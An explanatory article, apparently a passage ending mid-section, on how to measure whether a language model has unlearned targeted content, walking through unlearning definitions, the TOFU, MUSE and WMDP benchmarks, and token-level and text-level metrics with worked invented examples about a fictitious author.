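# Measuring whether a language model has stopped producing targeted content: metrics and their sensitivity

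## What it means to say a model has stopped producing something

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that certain data or content no longer affects what it does. In large language models, the programs behind chatbots, the target may be a private person's details, the text of a copyrighted novel, or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. The idea drew more attention from about 2016, when the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gave people a right to have their personal data erased, and engineers had to ask what erasure means for a model already trained on that data. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 180 papers on the subject published since 2021.

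Anyone who applies an unlearning method has to check whether it worked. The check usually produces a number, which depends on the model but also on the text the evaluator looks for, the prompts, and the rule for choosing the model's words.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score zᵢ for every token i in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

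pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A decoding rule picks one token from this distribution. The program appends the token to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and continues until the rule picks a token that marks the end of the answer.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so each prompt gives one fixed output. Sampling draws each next token at random from the distribution, so the same prompt can give different outputs. Two settings often adjust the draw. The temperature T divides every score before the softmax, so a value below 1 concentrates probability on the leading tokens and a value above 1 spreads it out. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. These choices don't change the weights, the learned numbers from which the model computes its scores. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point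 out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a single model can give significantly different sets of outputs for the same prompt under different sampling settings.

Suppose a model is trained on the question "Where was the author Nils Tamboro born?" and the answer "Nils Tamboro was born in the city of Porto", where Tamboro is an invented author. Suppose also that the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits the answer into ten: Nils, Tam, boro, was, born, in, the, city, of, Porto. Only the tenth token gives the birthplace. The name is already in the question, and the rest is ordinary English to which almost any model would assign a high probability. Given the first nine tokens, the trained model might assign Porto a probability of 0.92, while a model trained on no text about Tamboro would spread its probability over hundreds of cities.

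### What unlearning sets out to do

The forget set contains the texts or question-answer pairs whose content the model should stop producing, here the pair about Tamboro and any others about him. The retain set contains comparable data whose content the model should still be able to produce after unlearning, such as questions about other invented authors. The original model is trained on both sets, and an unlearning method turns it into the unlearned model. A retrained reference model is trained without the forget set and serves as the standard for how a model behaves when it has never learned that content.

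Gradient ascent, one of the simplest unlearning methods, reverses the training objective on the forget set, so that the correct tokens lose probability. Other methods train the model to reply "I don't know", scramble its internal activations on the targeted subject, or leave the weights unchanged and intervene in the prompt or the output. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort methods by whether they aim to eliminate the model's internal knowledge of the forget set or accept that the knowledge may remain and restrict the output.

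The strictest definition of success comes from machine-learning research that predates chatbots. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for it. Because training is partly random, the definition compares distributions over models rather than single models. Exact unlearning requires the distribution of unlearned models to equal that of models retrained on the retain set alone. Approximate unlearning allows a distance of at most some tolerance τ between the two. Evaluators can measure that distance in the weights or in behaviour, but to measure it in behaviour they must first fix the prompts and the decoding rule.

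Under this definition, an unlearned model need not fail on every item in the forget set. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dataset of shapes from which someone deletes two circles and a star. A model retrained on the remaining shapes still gets the deleted circles right, because many other circles remain, but gets the star wrong, because few other stars do. A faithful unlearning method should reproduce both results. Triantafillou and colleagues call this goal "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, of which the forget set is only a sample. The right reference for that would be a model that never trained on any instance of the concept or behaviour, but in practice it may be impossible to list every instance. Tamboro's birthplace resembles the star if it occurs in a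 single document. Knowledge of how viruses spread resembles the circles, because it is scattered over thousands of textbooks and articles, and deleting a few of them would hardly reduce it.

Qiu and colleagues do not use a retrained model as a direct reference, because retraining a large model is generally infeasible and outside auditors cannot see the training data. They require only that the unlearned model no longer memorise the forget set and that it preserve all other content. This is easier to check but establishes less. Yoon and colleagues observe that blanket refusal can lower a word-overlap score towards zero while the model still differs from a retrained one, which may give partly correct or at least sensible answers.

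### Three claims behind one phrase

Someone who reports that a model "has stopped producing" Tamboro's birthplace may be making any of three claims.

The one-prompt claim, which a single test can settle, is that the model does not write the content in response to a particular prompt under a particular decoding rule.

The any-prompt claim is that the model does not write the content in response to any reasonable prompt. Reasonable prompts include paraphrases of the question, translations, and requests that bury the question in a longer task. The evaluator has to state whether they also include jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Prompts that give away the answer must be excluded. If the user writes that Tamboro comes from the large Portuguese city at the mouth of the Douro, a model that was not trained on any text containing his name can still reply "Porto".

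The weights claim is that the model's weights no longer contain the information. Evaluators can't look up a fact such as a birthplace in the weights as they could in a database, so they have to infer its absence from the model's behaviour, its internal activations or its response to further training.

Invented figures for the tenth token, with the first nine in place, show how the claims come apart:

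| Next token | Original model | Unlearned model | Retrained reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porto | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Lisbon | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| All others together | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.96 |

If no other token has a probability above 0.35, the unlearned model always writes Lisbon under greedy decoding, so the one-prompt claim holds for that decoding rule. Sampling from the same distribution gives Porto about three times in ten. Porto's probability of 0.30 is thirty times what the retrained reference model assigns it, which is hard to explain unless some trace of the training remains.

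*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a 2026 survey, ranks the possible meanings from weakest to strongest. The weakest is behavioural suppression, where the outputs vanish under standard prompts but the knowledge may persist. Next is a state in which the internal traces of that knowledge are weaker but partial recovery remains possible. The strongest is behaviour equivalent to that of a model trained from scratch without the forget set.

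A higher claim on the ladder does not always imply the ones below it. The any-prompt claim does imply the one-prompt claim, provided the decoding rule is the same. But if the weights claim means only that the forget set has left no influence, it does not imply the any-prompt claim. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a deleted phone number, which a model may still generate from what it has learned about other phone numbers. Their other example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences. Its training data held no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it did include people's own photographs, some from Disney World, and the model can produce pictures that resemble the character. The any-prompt claim also does not imply the weights claim, because an output filter may keep Porto out of every reply without changing the weights.

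### Which claim each use needs

Copyright mainly concerns outputs. In United States law, according to Bogen and colleagues, a central question is whether an output is "substantially similar" in expression to the protected work, and facts and ideas are not protected. Tamboro's birthplace would therefore raise no copyright problem, though a page of his biography might. A rights holder needs something close to the any-prompt claim, applied to passages that resemble the original as well as to exact copies. This is hard to measure because no formula computes substantial similarity. The weights claim matters less for copyright, although a court might still order the destruction of an infringing artefact.

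A privacy complaint may call for removing data from a model or only for suppressing its output. If a person objects that a company trained on their data without consent, the natural remedy is removal, meaning a model that has not trained on the data. It may not matter that the model can still infer something about the person from other, properly obtained sources. Ren and colleagues also expect data-protection law to call for strong guarantees of removal. If the worry is that strangers can obtain the person's address, the remedy needs to keep the model from revealing it in response to any reasonable prompt. The Court of Justice of the European Union set a precedent for suppression alone in 2019, when it accepted that Google could suppress search results in the member states without necessarily deleting the underlying data. Bogen and colleagues stress that how far the GDPR's right to erasure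 reaches into a trained model is still in dispute.

Researchers disagree about whether hazardous knowledge must be removed from a model or only kept out of its output. Ren and colleagues think that suppressing the output may be enough. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, want the knowledge removed, arguing that a model without it is of little use to an attacker even after a successful jailbreak. Which claim a developer needs to establish depends largely on the attacker's access to the model. A company that serves its model over the internet can add filters and monitor use, so a well-tested any-prompt claim, jailbreaks included, may be enough. Once the weights are public, anyone can leave the filters off or train the model further, and only a model that meets the weights claim offers much protection. Even then, someone could work out formulas for toxic molecules from high-school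 chemistry, as Bogen and colleagues note, and removing all of that chemistry would damage the model far more than most developers would accept.

### From a reference answer to a verdict

Every measurement of forgetting runs through the same chain of choices, though published results often state only some of them.

1. The evaluator fixes a reference answer, the target text against which to score the model. For Tamboro it could be the whole ten-token sentence or the single word "Porto", and the two give different scores.
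2. They write a prompt, which may be the question exactly as it stood in training, a paraphrase, or the opening words of a passage for the model to continue.
3. They choose a decoding rule and, if they sample, how many answers to draw. Some metrics skip this step, because they read the probabilities of the reference answer directly and the model writes nothing.
4. They score the item, for instance by the probability of the reference answer or by the words that the model's own answer shares with it.
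5. They aggregate the scores over the forget set, often by taking the mean. On 400 items, a mean of 0.05 fits a model that earns a little credit everywhere. It fits equally well a model that reproduces 20 answers perfectly and scores zero on the other 380.
6. They compare the result with something: a fixed threshold, the original model or the retrained reference model.
7. They reach a verdict, that the content is present or that it is gone.

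The verdict can be wrong in two ways, as a false positive or a false negative. Here "positive" means that the content is present, not that unlearning succeeded. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in the same sense when it calls a group of models trained on the target knowledge the "positive pool". A false negative is a verdict that the content is gone although the model can still produce it. An evaluator would make this error with the unlearned model in the table by taking a single greedy answer, reading "Lisbon" and concluding that the birthplace has disappeared.

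A false positive is a finding that a model has the content when it never learned it. Suppose a model with no knowledge of Tamboro guesses "Nils Tamboro was born in the city of Lisbon". Eight of the reference answer's nine words appear in the right order, so a simple word-overlap score is 0.89 even though the one informative word, the city's name, is wrong. Dorna and colleagues warn that a high score can come from parts of the answer unrelated to the target fact.

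A false negative is the more serious error for the person whose data is at stake, because it means certifying a deletion that did not happen. False positives are also harmful, because they push developers to continue unlearning after the content is gone, which degrades the model further.

### What TOFU, MUSE and WMDP test

Dorna and colleagues identify three benchmarks (standard tests) as the most cited and used in the field. These benchmarks differ at almost every step of the chain.

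TOFU, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, consists of questions about 200 fictitious authors. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each author from preset attributes such as birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' professions. They then trained models on all 4,000 pairs. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, and the retain set covers the rest. The models cannot have learned the facts elsewhere because the facts are invented. The facts are also added late, in a short additional round of training, so training a reference model without the forget set takes little compute. To test a model, Maini and colleagues ask it the questions directly, record the probability it gives to the answers and the overlap between its greedy answers and the reference answers, and compare the model statistically with the reference model.

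The paper's results also show that a model can score well above zero on material it has never seen. Llama-2-7B, a model released by Meta, had a word-overlap score of 0.36 on questions about the fictitious authors before it was trained on any of them, and 0.98 afterwards. Phi-1.5, a smaller model, scored 0.44 before and 0.87 after. A score near 0.4 on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model retains any of the content.

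*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses two forget sets of real text, one made from about 0.8 million tokens of BBC news articles published after August 2023 and the other from the Harry Potter novels. The retain set for the news is more news articles. For the novels it is a fan-written encyclopaedia about the series, on the grounds that a model may still discuss Harry Potter as long as it does not reproduce the books. The model gets two kinds of prompt. One is the opening of a passage to continue, and the score is the overlap between the model's continuation and the true one. The other is a question about the content, such as what position a named member of parliament has taken up. The passage prompts are more relevant to copyright, which does not cover the facts that the questions test for.

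Lee and colleagues add a privacy test of whether an observer could tell from the model's behaviour that the forget set was in the training data. In their example, knowing that a patient's record was used to train a diagnostic model would link the patient to the disease. Three further criteria matter to whoever runs the model: performance on the retain set, how well the method handles larger forget sets, and how well it handles repeated removal requests.

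WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, written by academics and technical consultants. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25 per cent. To avoid publishing dangerous material, Li and colleagues chose questions on the precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge instead of the knowledge itself. WMDP has no forget set in the strict sense and no retrained reference model. An unlearning method succeeds if accuracy on these questions falls while accuracy on general tests holds up.

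Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps that an attack requires. Yoon and colleagues read a low score more narrowly, as evidence that a capability is suppressed. Their reading is safer because a model that chooses the wrong answer from four options may still be able to give the right one in its own words.

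## Scoring the probability of the target text, token by token

To score a model without having it generate text, the evaluator gives it the question and the reference answer, then records the probability the model assigns to each token of the answer given the text before it. All token-level metrics are computed from these probabilities or from the model's ranking of possible tokens at each position.

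### Teacher forcing

Under teacher forcing, the model receives the correct preceding tokens at every step, whatever it would have written itself. To score the fourth token of the Tamboro answer, "was", the evaluator supplies the question and "Nils Tamboro". To score the fifth, "born", the evaluator supplies the question and "Nils Tamboro was", even if the model's top prediction for the fourth token was "comes". A wrong prediction at one position therefore doesn't affect the next. In ordinary generation, a model that wrote "Nils Tamboro comes" would continue from there and might never reach "was born".

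A single run of the language model over the question and the answer, called a forward pass, gives the next-token distributions for all ten positions. The model outputs a distribution after every position in the sequence, and each distribution depends only on the tokens before it.

Teacher forcing also bypasses refusals. Suppose an unlearning method has trained the model to open every answer about Tamboro with "I don't know". The birthplace then never appears in ordinary generation. Under teacher forcing, the refusal may lower the probability of only the first token, where the model predicts "I" instead of "Nils". From the second token on, the context already contains the start of the target answer, and the model may predict the remaining tokens as confidently as it did before unlearning.

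### Probability and loss

Let q be the question, a the reference answer, aᵢ its i-th token and |a| its number of tokens. The chain rule of probability gives the joint probability of the whole answer as a product:

P(a|q) = Πᵢ p(aᵢ | q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

The probability of the target text is the chance that one random sample, at temperature 1 and without a top-p cut-off, reproduces it token for token. Research on how models memorise their training data uses the same quantity. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), for example, uses the probability of a 50-token suffix given the 50 tokens before it in a training document.

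Suppose the original model, the unlearned model and the retrained reference model all give a probability of 0.98 to each of the first nine tokens of the Tamboro answer. This is plausible even for the reference model if it has learned the sentence pattern from questions about other authors. For the tenth token, Porto, the models' probabilities are 0.92, 0.30 and 0.01, as in the earlier example. The joint probabilities are then about 0.77, 0.25 and 0.008.

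Each factor in the product is at most 1, so long answers tend to have lower joint probabilities than short ones. Maini and colleagues therefore take the |a|-th root, P(a|q)^(1/|a|), which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities and also lies between 0 and 1. This length-normalised probability is 0.97, 0.87 and 0.62 for the three models. The reference model was never trained on the fact but still scores 0.62, because nine of the ten tokens are easy to predict without it. For the same reason, the unlearned model's score falls by only a tenth, although the probability of "Porto" falls by two-thirds.

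*Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) distinguishes forget-specific tokens in a forget-set text, such as names, dates and quantities, from structural tokens, such as function words, punctuation and stock phrases. The paper uses this to decide which tokens an unlearning method should act on, but the distinction applies equally to scoring. An average over all tokens mostly measures the structural ones. Scoring only the forget-specific tokens would be more informative, but it requires labelling them first, which is a lot of work for a large forget set.

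The loss is the average negative logarithm of the token probabilities:

loss = −(1/|a|) Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

The loss is 0 when the model gives every reference token a probability of 1, and it has no upper limit. The three models have losses of 0.03, 0.14 and 0.48. Evaluators also report perplexity, which is usually the exponential of this loss.

For a single answer, the loss and the length-normalised probability are equivalent measures, since the second equals exp(−loss). Their averages over a forget set, however, can give different pictures of how much the model has forgotten. If 99 of 100 answers have a loss of 0.03 and one has a loss of 50, the mean loss is 0.53, which corresponds to a length-normalised probability of 0.59. Yet 99 of the answers still have a probability of 0.97, and the mean probability is 0.96. An evaluator who looked only at the mean loss could report substantial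 forgetting when the model had forgotten only one answer.

The loss is also weaker evidence after gradient ascent, because that method directly raises the loss on the forget set. A high loss afterwards shows that the optimisation ran as intended, but not necessarily that the content is gone.

Absolute probabilities are also hard to interpret. Maini and colleagues point out that two models trained without the forget set, differing only in their random seed, can assign it different probabilities. A lower probability also does not always change what the model writes. If the probability of "Porto" falls from 0.92 to 0.40 and no other token reaches 0.40, greedy decoding still gives "Porto". Conversely, the greedy answer can become wrong while the probability of the reference answer stays the same, which Maini and colleagues call an "illusion of forgetting".

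### Exact Memorisation

Exact Memorisation (EM) ignores the size of the probabilities and counts how often the reference token ranks first:

EM = (1/|a|) Σᵢ 1{aᵢ is the most probable token given q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁}

The indicator 1{·} equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. EM ranges from 0 to 1, and it equals 1 when the model's top prediction is correct at every position.

The metric comes from *Memorization Without Overfitting*, in which Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) tracked how much text a model memorises during training. They needed a measure that took little enough compute to run repeatedly and was precise enough to indicate what the model would remember. They acknowledge that EM can also be seen simply as accuracy at predicting the next token. They also note that text the model has memorised exactly is extractable by definition, so the amount of such text gives a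 kind of lower bound on what someone could extract.

A low EM in an unlearning test doesn't show that the content is absent, because EM is only a lower bound. The model may still produce the text in response to another prompt or under another decoding rule.

EM also gives every token equal weight. In the Tamboro example, the retrained reference model predicts every token correctly except Porto, nine out of ten, so its EM is 0.9. An evaluator who interpreted 0.9 as strong memorisation would be reporting a false positive.

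### Extraction Strength

Wang, Han and colleagues (*Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, 2024) and Dorna and colleagues both trace Extraction Strength (ES) to Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, 2020). Carlini and colleagues call a string extractable if some prefix makes the model produce it, and "k-eidetic memorised" if it also appears in at most k training examples. They worry more about small values of k, since a model's ability to spell a common word reveals nothing about any particular document.

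That definition gives a yes or a no, and it ranges over every possible prefix, which nobody can search completely. ES restricts the search and turns the answer into a graded score. The only prefixes it allows are the question followed by the opening tokens of the reference answer. If k is the smallest number of reference tokens that the evaluator must supply before greedy decoding writes the rest exactly, then

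ES = 1 − k/|a|

ES is 1 if the model writes the whole answer from the question alone, and 0 if the evaluator has to supply all of it.

An outsider would rarely have such prefixes. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) distinguishes "discoverable" memorisation, which testers find by prompting with the true training text, from "extractable" memorisation, which an attacker can reach without access to the training set. Earlier work had reported far more discoverable than extractable memorisation. The paper considers one possible explanation, that true prefixes draw out orders of magnitude more training text than realistic attacks do. A high ES may therefore overstate what an outsider could obtain by prompting the model.

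A single teacher-forced pass can replace the slow procedure that the definition suggests, in which the evaluator supplies no tokens, then one, then two, and lets the model write a completion each time. Call a position a hit if the reference token is the model's top prediction there, and a miss otherwise. If the evaluator supplies the first k tokens and every later position is a hit, greedy decoding reproduces the rest of the reference. It selects the reference token at position k + 1, so at position k + 2 the model has the same input as under teacher forcing and selects the reference token again, and so on to the end. If some later position is a miss, greedy decoding follows the reference until the first miss and departs from it there.

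The completion is therefore exact if and only if no miss occurs after position k, and the smallest such k is the position of the last miss:

ES = 1 − (position of the last miss) / |a|

with the position set to 0 if there is no miss. Wang and colleagues instead test successive values of k, or use a binary search, which they justify by observing that the condition is "approximately monotonic" in k. By the argument above it is exactly monotonic, apart from ties between tokens and small rounding differences between runs.

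The position of a single miss makes no difference to EM and a large difference to ES:

| Position of the miss | The model's top prediction there | EM | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Token 4 | "comes" instead of "was" | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Token 9 | "called" instead of "of" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Token 10 | "Lisbon" instead of "Porto" | 0.9 | 0.0 |

The misses at tokens 4 and 9 concern phrasing, and in both cases the model still predicts Porto correctly. But if the model prefers "the city called" to "the city of", ES falls from 1.0 to 0.1, while losing the birthplace itself lowers it by only another 0.1. ES cannot exceed EM, because every token after the last miss is a hit. Despite this sensitivity to late misses, Dorna and colleagues found ES to be the most reliable of the twelve metrics they tested.

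The values in the table depend on how one counts k. In the formula that Wang and colleagues print, the supplied text stops before token k and the required completion starts after it, so token k belongs to neither part. Dorna and colleagues print the same formula. The table avoids this gap by taking k as the number of supplied tokens. But Wang and colleagues also describe a search that starts at k = 1, and under that convention a perfect ten-token answer would score 0.9 instead of 1. The discrepancy is 1/|a|, so it matters mainly for short answers.

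A long prefix does not seem to make every passage from a book extractable. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), longer prefixes made more passages extractable from books in the training data, but the gains levelled off, and most passages from the collection could not be extracted even from Llama 3.1 70B, a large model from Meta. For a control book outside the training data, no text was extractable at any prefix length.

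False positives are more likely when answers are short. If the reference answer ended in "Porto, Portugal", the comma and the country would add two tokens, and a model with no knowledge of Tamboro could miss "Porto" but get both of those right. Its ES would be 1 − 10/12, or about 0.17.

### Paraphrased probability and Truth Ratio

All the scores so far use one wording of the answer, usually the one the original model saw in training. Maini and colleagues expect the probability of that wording to be inflated relative to other wordings of the same answer. Paraphrased probability therefore applies the probability formula to a reworded correct answer, such as "Nils Tamboro's birthplace is Porto". It runs from 0 to 1, and a high value means that the model gives the correct answer a high probability even when the wording differs from the memorised sentence.

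Truth Ratio compares that paraphrase with wrong answers. For TOFU, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write one paraphrase of each answer and five versions that kept the sentence pattern but changed the fact. In one of their examples the correct paraphrase gives an author's genre as historical fiction, and a wrong version gives it as romance. With ã for the paraphrase and A for the set of wrong answers â, the metric is

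R = [ (1/|A|) Σ P(â|q)^(1/|â|) ] / P(ã|q)^(1/|ã|)

where the sum runs over the wrong answers in A. R starts at 0 and has no upper limit. A value well below 1 means that the correct answer is more probable than the wrong ones. A value near 1 means that the model hardly distinguishes them, as one would expect of a model that never saw the fact. A value far above 1 is suspicious in its own way, because ordinary training on other data would not normally push the correct answer below all the alternatives.

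In the Tamboro example, we split the paraphrase into seven tokens: Nils, Tam, boro, 's, birthplace, is, Porto. We assume that every model gives each of the first six a probability of 0.6 and gives Porto and Lisbon the same probabilities as before. The five wrong answers name Lisbon and four other cities. The original and reference models give each of those four a probability of 0.01, and the unlearned model gives each 0.05. The first six tokens are the same in the paraphrase and every wrong answer, so their probabilities cancel, and R depends only on the cities.

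The invented figures give these scores:

| Metric | Original model | Unlearned model | Retrained reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint probability | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.008 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Loss | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| EM | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| ES | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Paraphrased probability (length-normalised) | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.52 | 0.82 | 1.03 |

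The unlearned model has the same EM and ES scores as the reference model, which never saw the fact, but it falls between the original and reference models on every other metric in the table. The original model makes Porto 92 times as probable as Lisbon, yet its Truth Ratio is still 0.52 because the seventh root compresses the difference.

Published Truth Ratios use different formulas, so readers who compare them need to know which one was used. In Maini and colleagues' formula, a higher value on the forget set means less knowledge. Dorna and colleagues divide the probability of the correct paraphrase by the sum of that probability and the probability of a wrong answer. Their result runs from 0 to 1, and a higher value means more knowledge. Their version gives 0.66, 0.55 and 0.49 for the length-normalised probabilities above, with the mean over the wrong answers as the second term of the sum.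 They also describe a third version, which takes the smaller of the ratio and its inverse, so the score peaks at 1 when the model favours neither answer.

### Models that score low for the wrong reason

EM and ES use only the top-ranked token, so a reference token that ranks second counts as a miss. Suppose that a model was trained on a person's ten-digit phone number, with one token per digit, and that after unlearning the correct digit always ranks second with a probability of 0.4. EM and ES are both 0 on the digits, but anyone who can see the ranking can recover the entire number by taking the second choice at every step. An unlearning method that lowers the correct token's probability only until it loses first place would produce such a model. A model that had never seen the number would also score close to 0 on ES, but its length-normalised probability would be about 0.1 instead of 0.4,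 so that metric easily separates the two.

Unlearning can instead lower the probability of the exact training sentence while leaving the model able to say in other words that Tamboro comes from Porto. Probability, loss, EM and ES on the reference answer can then all indicate forgetting even though the model retains the fact. These scores depend on wording even before any unlearning. Wang and colleagues computed ES on the smallest TOFU forget set for two models that had been trained on it. Llama-2-7B scored 0.80 on the original answers and 0.40 on paraphrases, and Phi-1.5 scored 0.60 and 0.16.

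Paraphrased probability and Truth Ratio reduce this dependence, but each still relies on one paraphrase. A model could give that paraphrase a low probability and still state the birthplace in a third wording, in another language, or in reply to the question "Which author comes from Porto?". Maini and colleagues raise the same worry about unlearning itself, which may change a model's outputs only for a particular query and others close to it.

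The most destructive case is a model whose probabilities have collapsed on all text. Maini and colleagues give an example that answers a question about an author's plans with a few sensible words followed by "running running running". At the extreme, a model might give every token in a vocabulary of V tokens the same probability, 1/V. Its loss would be very high, and EM and ES would be close to 0. Correct and wrong answers would all have a length-normalised probability of 1/V, so its Truth Ratio would be exactly 1, close to the value for the retrained reference model in the Tamboro example. All these metrics would indicate that the content was gone, even though the model would be useless.

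Computing the same metric on the retain set helps distinguish targeted forgetting from general collapse. Wang and colleagues found that gradient ascent reduced Llama-2-7B's ES from 0.77 to 0.00 on the TOFU forget set of ten authors, and from 0.83 to 0.00 on the retain set. Negative preference optimisation, which was designed to avoid such collapse, reduced ES to 0.09 on the forget set and 0.50 on the retain set.

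To compare methods fairly, Wang and colleagues mix the weights of the original and unlearned models. They use as much of the unlearned model as they can while keeping most of the original ES on retain data, with a target of 90 per cent for Llama-2-7B. After mixing, the gradient-ascent model's forget-set score was back at 0.70, compared with 0.77 before unlearning. This suggests that gradient ascent had achieved little selective forgetting on that task, although 0.70 is the mixture's score and does not measure what the collapsed weights contain. On the forget set of two authors, the same procedure left a score of 0.13, down from 0.80, so the outcome depends heavily on the task.

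Repeated deletion makes collapse more likely. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, studied models that receive successive unlearning requests. Different requests share many common words, and the updates for each request lower the probability of those words a little further, in the worst case almost to zero. When they applied gradient ascent to Llama-3-8B one request at a time, accuracy on both the forget and the retain data had dropped sharply after only 25 requests. Xu and colleagues therefore report one score for the forget set and one for the retain set. Each score is the geometric mean of probability, token-level accuracy and ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the reference.

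### Access and context

Probability, loss, paraphrased probability and Truth Ratio require the model's token probabilities. EM and ES require only the top prediction at each position, but the evaluator must still be able to insert the reference tokens into the model's answer. Someone with the weights can easily meet both requirements, but an outside auditor with only a chat window generally cannot compute any of these metrics. Truth Ratio also requires wrong answers that are as natural as the correct one, because an awkward wrong answer has a low probability for reasons unrelated to the fact. None of these metrics requires a retrained reference model, which is one reason Wang and colleagues limited their comparison to metrics of this kind.

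Each score also applies only to the prompt used to measure it. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) scored the same training passages in three open-weight models, first without additional context and then with retrieved texts of varying relevance placed before them. Many passages that were extractable without context remained so with it, especially when the prefix was long. Near the threshold for counting a passage as extractable, adding context made some passages extractable and others no longer extractable. A low token-level score on a question asked alone therefore supports, at most, the claim that the model is unlikely to produce the target text in response to that exact prompt. An item just below the threshold may cross it when a document is added to the same question.

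## Scoring the text that the model writes

Most generation-level metrics need only the model's reply and a reference answer, so anyone who can chat with the model can collect the replies to score. Comparing a reply with the reference is hard because a model asked where Nils Tamboro was born can state the right city in many ways, or write a sentence that closely resembles the reference but names the wrong city. The simplest metrics compare only wording, and later ones try to compare meaning. Published scores often use one greedy answer per question, so they leave out what the model would write under sampling.

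### Exact match and Extraction Likelihood

The strictest comparison gives an output 1 if it equals the reference answer and 0 if it differs at all. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, define exact match as the mean over a set D of question-answer pairs:

exact match = (1/|D|) Σ 1{f(q) = a}

Here f(q) is the model's reply to question q. Some papers abbreviate exact match as EM, but it is a different metric from Exact Memorisation. Under greedy decoding, an answer is an exact match when its Extraction Strength is 1 and the model also stops where the reference answer stops. An exact match on a long answer is strong evidence of memorisation, but a score of 0 is weak evidence of forgetting, because a model gets 0 even if it only leaves out a phrase like "the city of".

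Partial credit usually comes from n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. Extraction Likelihood, from *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* by Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), combines n-gram overlap with prefixes of every length. The evaluator cuts the target text at one position after another, gives the model everything before the cut and lets it continue. For a text x of T tokens,

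ELₙ(x) = (1/(T − n)) Σₜ overlapₙ( f(x₁ … xₜ₋₁), xₜ … x_T )

where t runs from 1 to T − n, and overlapₙ is the share of n-grams in the model's continuation that also occur in the true remainder.

With n = 3 and the question in front, the ten-token Tamboro answer has seven cuts. Suppose the model always follows the reference sentence but ends it with "Lisbon". At the first cut, seven of the eight three-token runs it writes match the reference. At the seventh cut, one of the two runs matches. The average fraction that match over the seven cuts is 0.75, although the model never names the right city.

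Extraction Likelihood handles refusals better. If a model replies "I don't know" to the bare question but completes the sentence correctly once given "Nils", the overlap is 0 at the first cut and 1 at the other six, so the score is 0.86. A metric that scored only the reply to the bare question would miss this content. Extraction Likelihood requires one generation per cut, and the evaluator must be able to write the start of the model's answer, which many chat services don't allow.

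### ROUGE-L by hand

ROUGE-L is the most common way to give partial credit for wording in this field. It uses the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that appear in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that list has ℓ words, the reference answer m words and the output k words, then

recall = ℓ/m

precision = ℓ/k

F1 = 2ℓ/(m + k)

F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Extra words in a long answer lower F1 but not recall. TOFU uses recall, and MUSE uses F1 for its passage test.

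The reference answer "Nils Tamboro was born in the city of Porto" has nine words if one splits it at the spaces, though ROUGE programs apply their own splitting rules. Four possible outputs score as follows:

| Output | ℓ | Recall | F1 | Gives the birthplace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nils Tamboro was born in the city of Lisbon | 8 | 0.89 | 0.89 | No |
| He comes from Porto | 1 | 0.11 | 0.15 | Yes |
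| I don't know | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | No |
| I'm sorry, I don't know where Nils Tamboro was born | 4 | 0.44 | 0.42 | No |

An evaluator might count the content as present when recall is at least 0.5. The reply with the wrong city then counts as present, which is a false positive if the model never learned the fact. "He comes from Porto" counts as gone, which is a false negative. Both refusals also count as gone. That describes these replies correctly, but it is a false negative if the model gives the birthplace when someone rephrases the question.

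Changing the cut-off would not fix this, because any cut-off low enough to catch the leak would also flag the polite refusal and the answer that names the wrong city. The polite refusal repeats the name and the verb from the question, so its recall score is four times the leak's.

### The two text scores in MUSE

In MUSE, Lee and colleagues compute a verbatim score from the passage prompts and a knowledge score from the questions. With x₁ … x_l as the opening of a passage x, the verbatim score is

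VerbMem = (1/|D|) Σ ROUGE-L F1( f(x₁ … x_l), the rest of x )

The knowledge score is the mean over the questions:

KnowMem = (1/|D|) Σ ROUGE( f(q), a )

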